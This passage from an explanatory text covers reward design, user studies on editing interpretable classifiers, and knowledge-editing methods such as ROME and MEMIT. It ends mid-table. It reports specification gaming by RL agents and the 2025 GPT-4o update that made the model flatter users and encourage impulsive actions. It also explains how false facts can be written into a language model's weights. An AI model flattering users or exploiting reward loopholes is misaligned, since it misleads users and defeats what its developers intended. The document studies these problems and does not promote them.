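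The participants came from a software company's mailing list for people interested in machine learning, and all of them had worked on at least one machine-learning project, so the study doesn't show that lay users can steer a classifier in this way. Even these experienced participants found it hard to predict what a cost would do, and much of the difficulty came from the interface. Kapoor and colleagues saw participants adjust one cost at a time just to learn its effect, and some used their fingers to keep track of which cell matched which.

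The researchers also gave the participants their goals. In real use, someone has to judge how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed fracture. A radiologist or a patient may be better placed to do that than an engineer, but this experiment didn't test it. It also didn't measure the adjusted classifiers on new cases. Kapoor and colleagues expected the gains to carry over, because the model that classified each case in the grid had been trained on all the others.

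### Rewards written by hand

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the whole objective, so a mistake in it can affect everything the system learns. DeepMind (2020) defines "specification gaming" as exploiting a loophole in the stated task at the expense of the intended result. DeepMind attributes the problem to how people specify the task, since an algorithm that finds a high-scoring loophole is working as designed.

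The obvious reward is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An agent may learn slowly from this because it might act for a long time before it succeeds. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. They mostly do it by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues reviewed research on self-driving cars and found that every publication they surveyed had designed its reward by trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% had used trial and error.

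Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do it. Most were doctoral students at American research universities, and all had used reinforcement learning, researched it, or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step.

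The reward function had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct answer gave 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, and 53% submitted a reward function that was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water, where an agent that maximised the reward would not do the task as well as possible.

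One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the numbers seem to rank the four situations sensibly. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can collect 0.3 again and again, while an agent that goes to eat risks losing 1 on every step of a long, thirsty walk back.

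Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose reward values by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant who did mention this warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would stay at the water to collect it. But the reward function this participant chose gave 0.5 for that situation, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

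Booth and colleagues report that earlier research found the same habit among non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback. If so, technical training doesn't reliably remove it, and experts and lay people may differ less in this kind of feedback than they seem to. Their study had no group of lay participants, so it can't measure the difference.

The researchers also report that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards, meaning the rewards suited one learning algorithm and worked badly with others. That is 15 of 22 people, excluding those who tried only one reward function or whose choice was invalid even in the easy layouts. They replaced each participant's algorithm with three standard ones and checked whether a reward the participant had tried and abandoned did much better than the submitted one with any of them. One person's discarded reward kept the agent fed for about 138,000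 steps over all of training, while the submitted one managed about 1,000 with the same algorithm. But participants had been asked to find the best combination for their own algorithm, so choosing a reward that suited it was not necessarily a mistake.

A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the same reward can succeed or fail depending on other training settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four numbers and ranked the versions by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. The new rankings barely correlated with the old ones (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means an identical order). A designer who sees an agent fail therefore can't easily tell whether the reward or the settings caused the failure, and trial and error may lead them to replace a sound reward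 with a worse one.

### User ratings in the reward for GPT-4o

Developers train large chatbots on a combination of many rewards, and they have to choose the weight of each one, as with $\lambda$. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

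The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Some invented numbers show how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer leads by

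$$(1-w) - 1.5w = 1 - 2.5w$$

At a weight of 0.1, the candid answer scores well above the flattering one. The two score the same at 0.4, and above that, training makes flattery more likely. Raising the weight is enough to cause this shift, even if users click exactly as before.

Users who clicked the buttons gave ordinary feedback on outputs. OpenAI's staff changed the objective when they decided to use those clicks as a reward and set how much they counted. The model's behaviour then changed for everyone, including people who had never rated an answer. This fits the idea that changing an objective has large effects, but it is weak evidence for how large they are. OpenAI published no measurement of the shift, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed.

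Before release, the model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to please raters would therefore probably do well in the trial, much as a network that relies on grey squares does well on validation images that contain them.

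Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking a release because of such judgements, even when trial results look good.

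## What people achieve when they can edit a model they can read

People who design rewards often can't predict how an agent will behave until it has trained on them. Some models have parameters that people can read, which lets them see the likely effect of a change before making it. In several experiments, people without technical training edited such models and researchers measured the results. These experiments test most directly whether changing a model works better than labelling, and who can do it.

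### Redrawing a risk curve

A generalised additive model is a more flexible version of the logistic regression in the funding example. It has a whole curve for each feature instead of a single weight:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Suppose $p$ is a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia and $x_1$ is the patient's age. The height of the curve $f_1$ at 85 is how much being 85 adds to the log odds of death. The model only adds up these heights, so a doctor who looks at the age curve sees everything the model does with age. For a yes-or-no feature, such as asthma, the curve is just two points.

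A much-cited pneumonia model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated these patients more intensively, so fewer of them died. If a hospital used such a model to decide who could safely go home, it might deny patients with asthma the care that had kept their death rate low.

In an invented example, asthma contributes −0.5 to the log odds, so a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10% gets a prediction of 6.3%, and one at 50% gets 37.8%. If a doctor sets the contribution to zero, the predictions return to 10% and 50%. Setting it to +0.3 raises them to 13.0% and 57.4%. The edit changes predictions for every patient with asthma and nobody else. It may not remove the whole error. If the records also list inhaler use, the model's curve for inhaler use may reflect some of the same misleading pattern.

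*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for making such edits in a web browser. In the paper's example, a doctor who expects the risk to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87 redraws that part of the curve to match. One panel updates the model's performance figures during the edit, and another describes the patients the edit affects. A third keeps a history, so the doctor can note the reason for each change and undo it later.

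The performance figures could mislead a doctor in the asthma case. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, so correcting the curve would probably make the model look less accurate on other records from the same hospitals. The doctor would have to disregard the figures and rely on knowing why those patients survived, which the records don't show.

A later paper on the tool, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), reports very positive reactions from two workshops for physicians. It also describes how two physicians on the research team edited models of sepsis and pneumonia risk to reflect their clinical knowledge, and says that a large hospital will use an adapted version of the sepsis model. Their work is good evidence that clinicians can make these edits with the developers close by, but weak evidence of how a clinician new to the tool would edit a model.

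### When only part of a model is readable

An additive model suits tables of measurements better than images, because a single pixel means little. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by working in two stages. The first estimates human-named concepts from an image, and the second computes the answer from those concepts alone.

For an X-ray of a knee, the concepts might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint, each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose the second stage calculates arthritis severity as the spur score plus twice the narrowing score. If the first stage estimates 0.9 for spurs and 0.1 for narrowing, the severity is 1.1. If a radiologist sees that the joint is clearly narrowed and changes the 0.1 to 1, the severity becomes 2.9.

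This corrects one patient's result without changing the weights of either stage. The next X-ray of the same kind will get the same wrong estimate unless someone saves the correction as a label and retrains the first stage. The correction is therefore closer to a label than to an edit of the additive model, even though the radiologist changes a value inside the model. It is also safer than such an edit, because a radiologist's mistake harms one prediction, while a doctor who wrongly redraws a curve changes the prediction for every patient whose value falls on that part of it.

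Some systems accept advice about models with no readable parts. *LIMEADE* (2020) starts from an explanation that lists, in understandable terms, the features that most influenced one prediction. The user gives advice in the same terms. The system then creates artificial examples that represent those features and retrains the original model on them, much as CAIPI does with its altered copies.

### Editing the words in a mail filter

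*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) compared labelling with editing. The 77 participants came from a university and the surrounding community, and none had done more programming than an introductory course. They had 30 minutes to train EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email client, to sort newsgroup messages into hockey and baseball as accurately as possible. The program started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones.

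One group of 37 people could only label messages. The other 40 people could also see which words the program used, add or remove words, and drag a bar to raise or lower a word's importance.

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely each word is to appear in each topic:

$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

Here $F_{nc}$ is the number of times word $n$ occurs in the labelled messages on topic $c$. The term $p_{nc}$ adds imaginary occurrences, normally one, so that a word that hasn't appeared yet doesn't get zero probability. Dragging a bar upwards increases $p_{nc}$.

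Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each topic's messages, and "stanley" occurs three times in hockey messages and never in baseball ones. The word's probability is 4/50 for hockey and 1/50 for baseball, so each appearance multiplies the odds of hockey by 4. If a user raises the word's $p$ for hockey from 1 to 11, its probability for hockey becomes 14/60, and each appearance multiplies the odds by almost 12. Changing this parameter has the same effect as adding ten invented occurrences of "stanley" to the hockey messages.

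EluciDebug rescales $p$ as labels arrive so that the user's advice keeps its share of the total. With a fixed $p$, new labels would gradually outweigh the advice. The rescaling also preserves bad advice until the user notices it and presses undo.

| | Labels only | Labels and word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | – | 34.5 |
| Words removed | – | 8.2 |
| Words reweighted | – | 18.3 |
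| Gain in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1, with the program's own word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, with all words but only the labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People who could edit words improved their classifiers about twice as much per action as people who could only label. They also ended with better classifiers, even though they performed only about 108 actions on average. Of these experiments, this one most clearly supports the idea that editing a model achieves more per piece of feedback than labeling does, and the people editing had no technical training.

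However, the last row of the table shows that the best classifiers in the study came from labels alone, once the program could use every word. For people who could only label, the program had always chosen the ten words that best separated the topics and ignored the rest. Kulesza and colleagues had picked that limit, which an engineer could have changed in a moment, because their own tests showed no improvement between 10 and 50 words. But when they retrained the classifiers afterwards on every word in the labelled messages, the labelling group's F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.94.

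The final row, however, compares only 182 labels with 47, because that analysis discarded all the word edits. It therefore doesn't show whether labelling works better than word editing. The researchers didn't test the word edits together with the full vocabulary, a combination that might have beaten both. After equal numbers of actions, the group with word edits did at least as well as the other group with either vocabulary. That suggests these participants chose more useful messages to label, perhaps because they could see what the program was getting wrong.

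Being able to edit words also seems to have discouraged people from labelling messages. Three participants who could edit words labelled none. Everyone in the other group labelled at least 56, more than the average for participants who could edit words.

Kulesza and colleagues then tested how well people understood the classifier. Participants saw three short training messages about swimming and tennis, predicted how a program trained on them would sort 12 more, and explained why. The group that had edited words averaged 15.8 points out of 24, compared with 10.4 for the labellers. About three-quarters of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious link to either sport. But during the test, only the word editors had a chart of the words the program used, which may explain part of the gap. Most people in both groups failed every question about the other factor the classifier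 uses, the relative number of messages on each topic.

The extra controls didn't seem to make the task harder. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the groups, and one participant who could only label called the session "a long 30 minutes". Participants who could edit words rated their version slightly more helpful (4.8 compared with 4.3 on a six-point scale).

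### Judging words one at a time

*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) reports a much less encouraging result from people with more training. All 25 participants had taken a machine-learning course or built a model. Each received a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier used about 6,460 words and short phrases, and participants decided, one at a time, whether to keep or drop each of the 56 most informative words.

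For each word, participants saw ten text snippets containing it and the F1 score the model would get with and without the word. The researchers calculated these scores on a separate development set of 100 reviews. The model retrained after every decision. Participants never saw the 2,500 reviews in the test set.

On average, people dropped 28 words. Participants could see F1 on the development set rise from 0.767 to 0.807, but the improvement did not carry over to the new reviews in the test set, where F1 fell from 0.774 to 0.763. Wu and colleagues found that this drop was not statistically significant, although with 25 people and their published standard deviation of 0.019, a drop of 0.011 would normally be significant.

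The scores were probably very noisy. Removing a single word seemed to change F1 by between 0.04 and 0.05 on average, which is implausibly large for one feature among thousands. With only 100 reviews, a few that happen to flip from right to wrong can produce a change of that size. Someone who accepts enough of these chance improvements ends up with a model that fits those 100 reviews but doesn't generalize to others.

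Participants rated the scores' importance at only 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own sense of whether a word was positive or negative. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave 100 crowdworkers invented scores, some of which contradicted common sense by implying, for example, that a model would do much better without the word "amazing". In a statistical model of the decisions, a word's emotional strength had about three times as much influence as the score, for both crowdworkers and practitioners. The practitioners were more consistent with each other, but despite their training, they did not use a noticeably different strategy.

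Wu and colleagues then simulated users in 97,200 runs to check that the result didn't depend on one dataset or on people stopping after 56 words. They varied how the simulated user decided (by emotional strength, by score or by a mixture), what the user changed, the learning algorithm and the strength of the penalty on large weights. They used samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 texts, drawn from film reviews, tweets and spam emails. A run ended only when the simulated user had rejected 1,000 changes in a row.

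None of the three ways of deciding had a significant overall effect on test performance. The changes helped slightly with 500 texts, had no clear effect with 1,000, and did slight harm with 5,000. They also helped in a pilot with only five training texts, but the resulting classifiers were little better than guessing. The final model's performance depended far more on the amount of data than on the choice of words, so Wu and colleagues suggest that labelling may be a better use of people's time.

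The researchers limit their findings to dropping or swapping simple word features in text classification, and say they aren't claiming that interactive machine learning fails. They add that participants could see a score and some snippets but not how the model worked, and that the model had to follow every decision. The simulated users also relied on a dictionary of emotional strength that ignores context. For example, it rates "Oscar" as neutral, although a film critic wouldn't use the word that way.

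### What advice from other lay people added

In *End-User Feature Labeling* (2013), Das, Moore and colleagues gave 43 people, none with a background in machine learning, 24 labelled newsgroup messages about computers, medicine, outer space and things for sale. The participants had 12 minutes to highlight any text that would help a computer recognise each topic, including phrases and punctuation that the algorithms did not yet use as features.

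Three algorithms that used these highlights all did significantly better than versions that ignored them. Words chosen by an oracle, as in the experiments of Raghavan and colleagues, were better still, by up to about 10% in F1. Including the features that participants had invented improved the scores slightly. An algorithm based on naive Bayes and one that the researchers had designed coped better with weak advice, gaining more from the highlights than a support vector machine did. Das and colleagues compared the highlights only with no advice, so we can't tell from their experiment whether 12 minutes of extra labelling would have helped more.

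*Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*, by Settles and Zhu, compares advice with labelling when people spend the same amount of time on each. It tests DUALIST, a program that asks people to label both documents and words and lets them add their own words. In an earlier experiment, people had used it to train nearly state-of-the-art classifiers within minutes, but there were only five of them, all computer science researchers. Settles and Zhu repeated the test with crowdworkers and analysed results from 171 of them.

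On messages about four scientific subjects, people with the full program trained significantly better classifiers in six minutes than people who could only label documents. On film reviews, ten minutes with the full program gave no significant advantage. Settles and Zhu then found that many people with the full program had never typed a word. On film reviews, the eight people who typed between 21 and 62 words did best, while labelling the words that the program suggested had no measurable effect. People chose how many words to type, so those who typed the most may simply have had the best intuitions.

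*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) also directly compares two kinds of feedback. Crowdworkers saw 20 messages about hockey or baseball, sorted by a classifier trained on only 16 messages. Some participants confirmed or corrected the classifier's label for each message, while others named the three most useful words and the sport they pointed to. When the researchers applied this feedback afterwards, labels raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and words raised it to 86.2%. Participants who named words gave about 60 pieces of advice each, compared with 20 labels, so words improved accuracy more per message but less per piece of feedback.

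### Correcting for people who repeat what the model told them

When a program shows people what it has learned, they may repeat its conclusions back to it. If it then treats their answers as new evidence, it counts the same data twice. In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) tested a way to prevent this. Their participants were 48 university students and researchers, three of whom they later excluded.

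The model predicted star ratings from 500 reviews of kitchen products. Participants used sliders to estimate how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant to the rating. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the model's estimates for the other.

The correction assumes that people start from the estimate they see and adjust it according to what they know. Dividing the odds in a person's answer by the odds the model displayed leaves only the person's contribution. For "good", the model displayed a relevance of 0.26 and people answered 0.71 on average, an answer that raises the odds by a factor of seven. For "best", the model displayed 0.89 and people answered 0.90 on average, which raises the odds by only a tenth. Without the correction, the model would treat the 0.90 as strong independent support for an estimate it had already made from its own data.

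| Mean squared error on 4,649 new reviews | Sliders start at zero | Sliders start at the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| Advice taken as given | 1.749 | 1.744 |
| Advice after correction | – | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people who had seen the model's estimates. The software did the arithmetic, so they didn't have to do anything. The method assumes that people combine the two sources of information rationally. Daee and colleagues admit that people often don't, but the assumption was evidently close enough to the truth for the correction to help.

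### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Labelled texts at the start | What people could say about words | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | 10 | Add, remove or reweight any word | Better than labels if the program uses few words |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues | 16 | Name three for each message | Better than labels |
| Das and colleagues | 24 | Highlight any text | Better than no advice |
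| Wu and colleagues | 400 | Keep or drop 56 words | No significant change |
| Daee and colleagues | 500 | Rate 70 words from 0 to 1 | Better than no advice |

The amount of training data explains part of the pattern. A classifier trained on ten messages has too little data to show which words are important, so almost anything a person knows adds information. After 400 reviews, it has learned much of this from the data. The simulations by Wu and colleagues support this explanation, as does the finding that the oracle's advice helps less as labels accumulate. But Daee and colleagues started with 500 reviews on a similar task, and their participants still reduced the error by about 5% before any correction. Plentiful data therefore can't fully explain why the practitioners failed to improve their models.

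The rest of the explanation is inference, because none of these experiments isolated the other differences. Being able to add words probably matters. Wu and colleagues' participants could only remove words from a model that already had all of them. Removing a useless word helps little, because a decent algorithm already gives it little influence, and removing a useful one does harm. EluciDebug's users added about four words for each one they removed, and DUALIST's most successful users were those who volunteered words.

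How strictly a model applies feedback probably matters too. In Wu and colleagues' study, a word that a practitioner removed stayed out of the model, however strongly the data supported it. Daee and colleagues instead treated each answer as evidence that the data could outweigh. Wu and colleagues suggest that this approach might have protected their models from bad decisions.

Wu and colleagues' experiment would have looked like a success, with a gain of 0.04, if they had reported only the scores that participants saw while they worked. They criticise EluciDebug for having no separate development set, so its users may have fitted their changes to the same messages that determined their final scores. The labelling group worked under the same conditions, so this doesn't obviously favour either group, but it makes the absolute scores less trustworthy.

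Visible scores can also affect what people try to achieve. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, a 2025 user study, 20 people chose a proxy, a measurable quantity for a model to predict in place of what they cared about. Seeing beforehand how well a model could predict each candidate made them faster, but it also biased them towards proxies that were easy to predict and didn't fit the purpose. Because the proxy was the model's objective, later tests against it wouldn't reveal a poor choice.

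### Frustration and trust

Smith-Renner and colleagues mainly studied how people feel about a model they can or cannot correct. They ran their experiment twice, with 180 crowdworkers each time, first with a classifier that was about 76% accurate and then with one that was about 94% accurate. Some participants saw the three words that had most influenced each answer, and the others did not. Within each of these groups, a third could correct labels, a third could suggest words, and a third could give no feedback.

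With the weaker classifier, seeing the influential words made people more frustrated and less trusting, apparently because they could see how poor its reasons were. Letting people give either kind of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. The worst combination was an explanation with no way to give feedback. With the better classifier, people were less frustrated overall, and neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. Asking people for words without showing them the classifier's own reasons lowered their trust, compared with doing neither.

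Many people also misunderstood when a model changes. Of the 60 who gave the weaker classifier no feedback, 53% still expected it to correctly classify a message it had previously got wrong. One thought that such programs "get better as they function". Only 13% explained that the classifier had nothing to learn from. Someone who thinks a model improves by itself may see no reason to correct it, or may credit their edits with improvements that never happened.

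The researchers told participants that their feedback would change the classifier after the 20th message, but they applied it only after the study ended. People who could give feedback were less frustrated with the weaker classifier even though their feedback had not yet changed it, so a user's satisfaction with an editing tool is not evidence that the edits work.

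## How a single fact is edited in a language model

EluciDebug's users could drag a bar to make one word count for more, but a large language model has no such control for a single fact about the Space Needle. GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, has 6 billion weights. Any weight that affects its answers about the tower also affects its answers about other things, so nobody can edit the fact by hand.

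In knowledge editing, a person supplies a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and a new answer, such as "Paris". A program then makes the edit. Many methods also require the person to specify which words name the subject.

A prompt with its right answer gives the same information as a labelled example. The person only states what one output should be, which anyone who knows the fact can do. The editing program then changes the model's parameters, and whoever sets it up makes the technical choices, such as which layer to change and what other knowledge to protect.

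### Looking for the fact

Many later methods build on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test a theory about where language models store facts. They did not intend it as a practical way to update models on a large scale.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the model used in most of the ROME experiments, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. In each layer, an attention component and a feed-forward module (or MLP) both add to each token's hidden state. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP processes each token separately.

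Causal tracing is a way of finding which of these components matter for a given fact. It runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its hidden states.
2. They add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. They keep the noise but put some of the recorded values back. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those values carried information that the model needed.

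Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the output of ten neighbouring feed-forward modules in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 6.6 percentage points. Restoring attention there raised it by only 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer feed-forward modules recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name. In GPT-2 XL, they edited the module at layer 18.

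The results vary a lot from fact to fact. When the researchers picked the best stretch of modules separately for each fact, the probability recovered to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed position. The last token also isn't always the important one. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Mitsubishi" mattered but "Electric" did not.

### Weights as a store of keys and values

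A feed-forward module contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's hidden state into a list of numbers $k$. The second, $W$, turns $k$ into the list $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the hidden state.

ROME treats $k$ as a key and $v$ as the value that $W$ returns for it. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the tower, and the value holds the information the module adds about it. One matrix can store many such pairs, though they interfere when their keys overlap. To make the model place the tower in Paris, ROME has to change the value that $W$ returns for the same key.

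It gets the key, $k_*$, by running the model on several short texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the keys at the last token. The texts begin with different random words so the edit won't depend on one context.

The new value, $v_*$, takes a search. The program keeps all the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a list of numbers $z$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the module returned it:

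$$v_* = \underset{z}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $o^*$ is the new answer and the $x_j$ are random opening words. $P$ gives the original model's probabilities, and $P_z$ gives them with $z$ in place of the module's output. The second term, weighted by $\mu$, penalizes changes to the model's continuation of $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", to keep the Space Needle a tower when its city changes. The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a video game, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

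Finally, ROME changes $W$. It looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise fits the old pairs as closely as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the old keys and those of $V$ their values, the problem is to minimise $\lVert \hat{W}K - V\rVert^2$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad C = KK^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

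$C$ summarises which directions the old keys point in and how strongly. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ turns it away from directions that many old keys share, so the edit disturbs those keys less. $\Lambda$ is the gap between the new value and the current one, scaled so that the edit closes it exactly. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

Nobody has a list of the keys that GPT-2 XL learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processed Wikipedia text. The formula also assumes that $W$ was already the best possible fit to its old pairs. This is a convenient approximation, because training minimises errors in predicting text rather than errors in fitting those pairs.

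### A model with two-number keys

Suppose keys and values each have only two numbers and $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The Space Needle has the key $k_* = (1, 0)$, and the program has found that $v_* = (0, 1)$ would make the model answer "Paris". Two other Seattle landmarks, Smith Tower and Pike Place Market, have the keys $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$.

If $C$ is also the identity, then $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$ and

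$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit changes the Space Needle's value to $(0, 1)$, as intended, but as a side effect it also changes Smith Tower's value from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. For any key $k$, the value changes by $\Lambda$ times the overlap between $C^{-1}k_*$ and $k$. That overlap is 0.6 for Smith Tower and zero for Pike Place Market, whose value stays the same.

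A better estimate of $C$ helps by shifting the damage towards rarer keys, but it generally can't remove it. Suppose the sample of old keys contains Smith Tower nine times and the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ once each. ROME then turns the update away from Smith Tower, whose value moves only to $(0.51, 0.89)$, but the value for Pike Place Market is now $(0.64, 0.36)$ instead of $(0, 1)$.

### Many facts at once

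ROME edits one fact at a time and works less well as edits accumulate. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) shows that ROME performed well on GPT-J for up to 10 facts but was already getting worse at 32. The same paper introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together.

MEMIT puts the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and computes a single update for the layer:

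$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

$R$ contains the gap between the wanted value and the current one for each new fact. $C_0$ has the same role as $C$ but includes a factor that sets how much the old knowledge counts relative to the new. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, in which ROME must store the new value exactly and MEMIT only has to reduce the error. In the two-number example with $C_0$ as the identity, MEMIT's formula moves the Space Needle's value halfway to the wanted one, giving $(0.5, 0.5)$.

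MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be safer. It first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. The update to layer 3 aims to close a sixth of the gap between the current state at layer 8 and this target. MEMIT then measures the gap again before each later update. The update to layer 4 aims to close a fifth of what remains, the update to layer 5 a quarter, and so on, until the update to layer 8 aims to close the rest.

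Neither method extends an edit to the reversed form of the fact. Editing "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", because the two sentences have different subjects and therefore different keys. Someone who wants to change both has to request both edits.

### Protecting chosen keys

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, presented as a small addition to methods such as MEMIT, restricts the directions in which an update may change $W$. It allows only changes that have no effect on a set of protected keys $K_0$. The program builds a projection matrix $P$ that removes from any update the part that would affect those keys. The update is then $\Delta P$, and

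$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The protected keys therefore return exactly the values they returned before, however large the edit is.

In the two-number example, the only direction with no overlap with Smith Tower is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Restricting the edit to that direction gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix stores the new fact exactly and returns $(0.6, 0.8)$ for Smith Tower, as before.

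| Edit | Space Needle $(1, 0)$ | Smith Tower $(0.6, 0.8)$ | Pike Place Market $(0, 1)$ | Size of change to $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| ROME, $C$ = identity | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| ROME, Smith Tower common in the sample | (0, 1) | (0.51, 0.89) | (0.64, 0.36) | 1.68 |
| MEMIT's formula, one layer, $C_0$ = identity | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
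| Projection away from Smith Tower | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.77 |

The size in the last column is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the four weights. Protecting Smith Tower makes the edit 25% larger than ROME's original edit and more harmful to Pike Place Market, which is unprotected. Protecting Pike Place Market as well would leave no direction for the edit, so the edit would be impossible.

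Real keys have thousands of numbers, so there are more possible directions, but Fang and colleagues protect 100,000 sampled keys, and almost no direction has zero overlap with all of them. The program therefore treats a direction as free if the overlap is below a small threshold, which makes the protection approximate.

The storage is approximate too, because AlphaEdit adds a penalty on the size of the update. In the example, with a penalty as strong as the one in the published formula, the edit would move the Space Needle's value only 39% of the way to the new one. How much this matters in a real model depends on how large the keys are compared with the penalty.

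### What the original tests reported

The main test for these methods has been CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues assembled for ROME. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. Generalisation measures how often the edit also succeeds when the prompt is reworded. Locality, which these papers call specificity, is the share of similar subjects for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability. For an edit about the Eiffel Tower, a similar subject might be the Louvre.

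| Published result | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|
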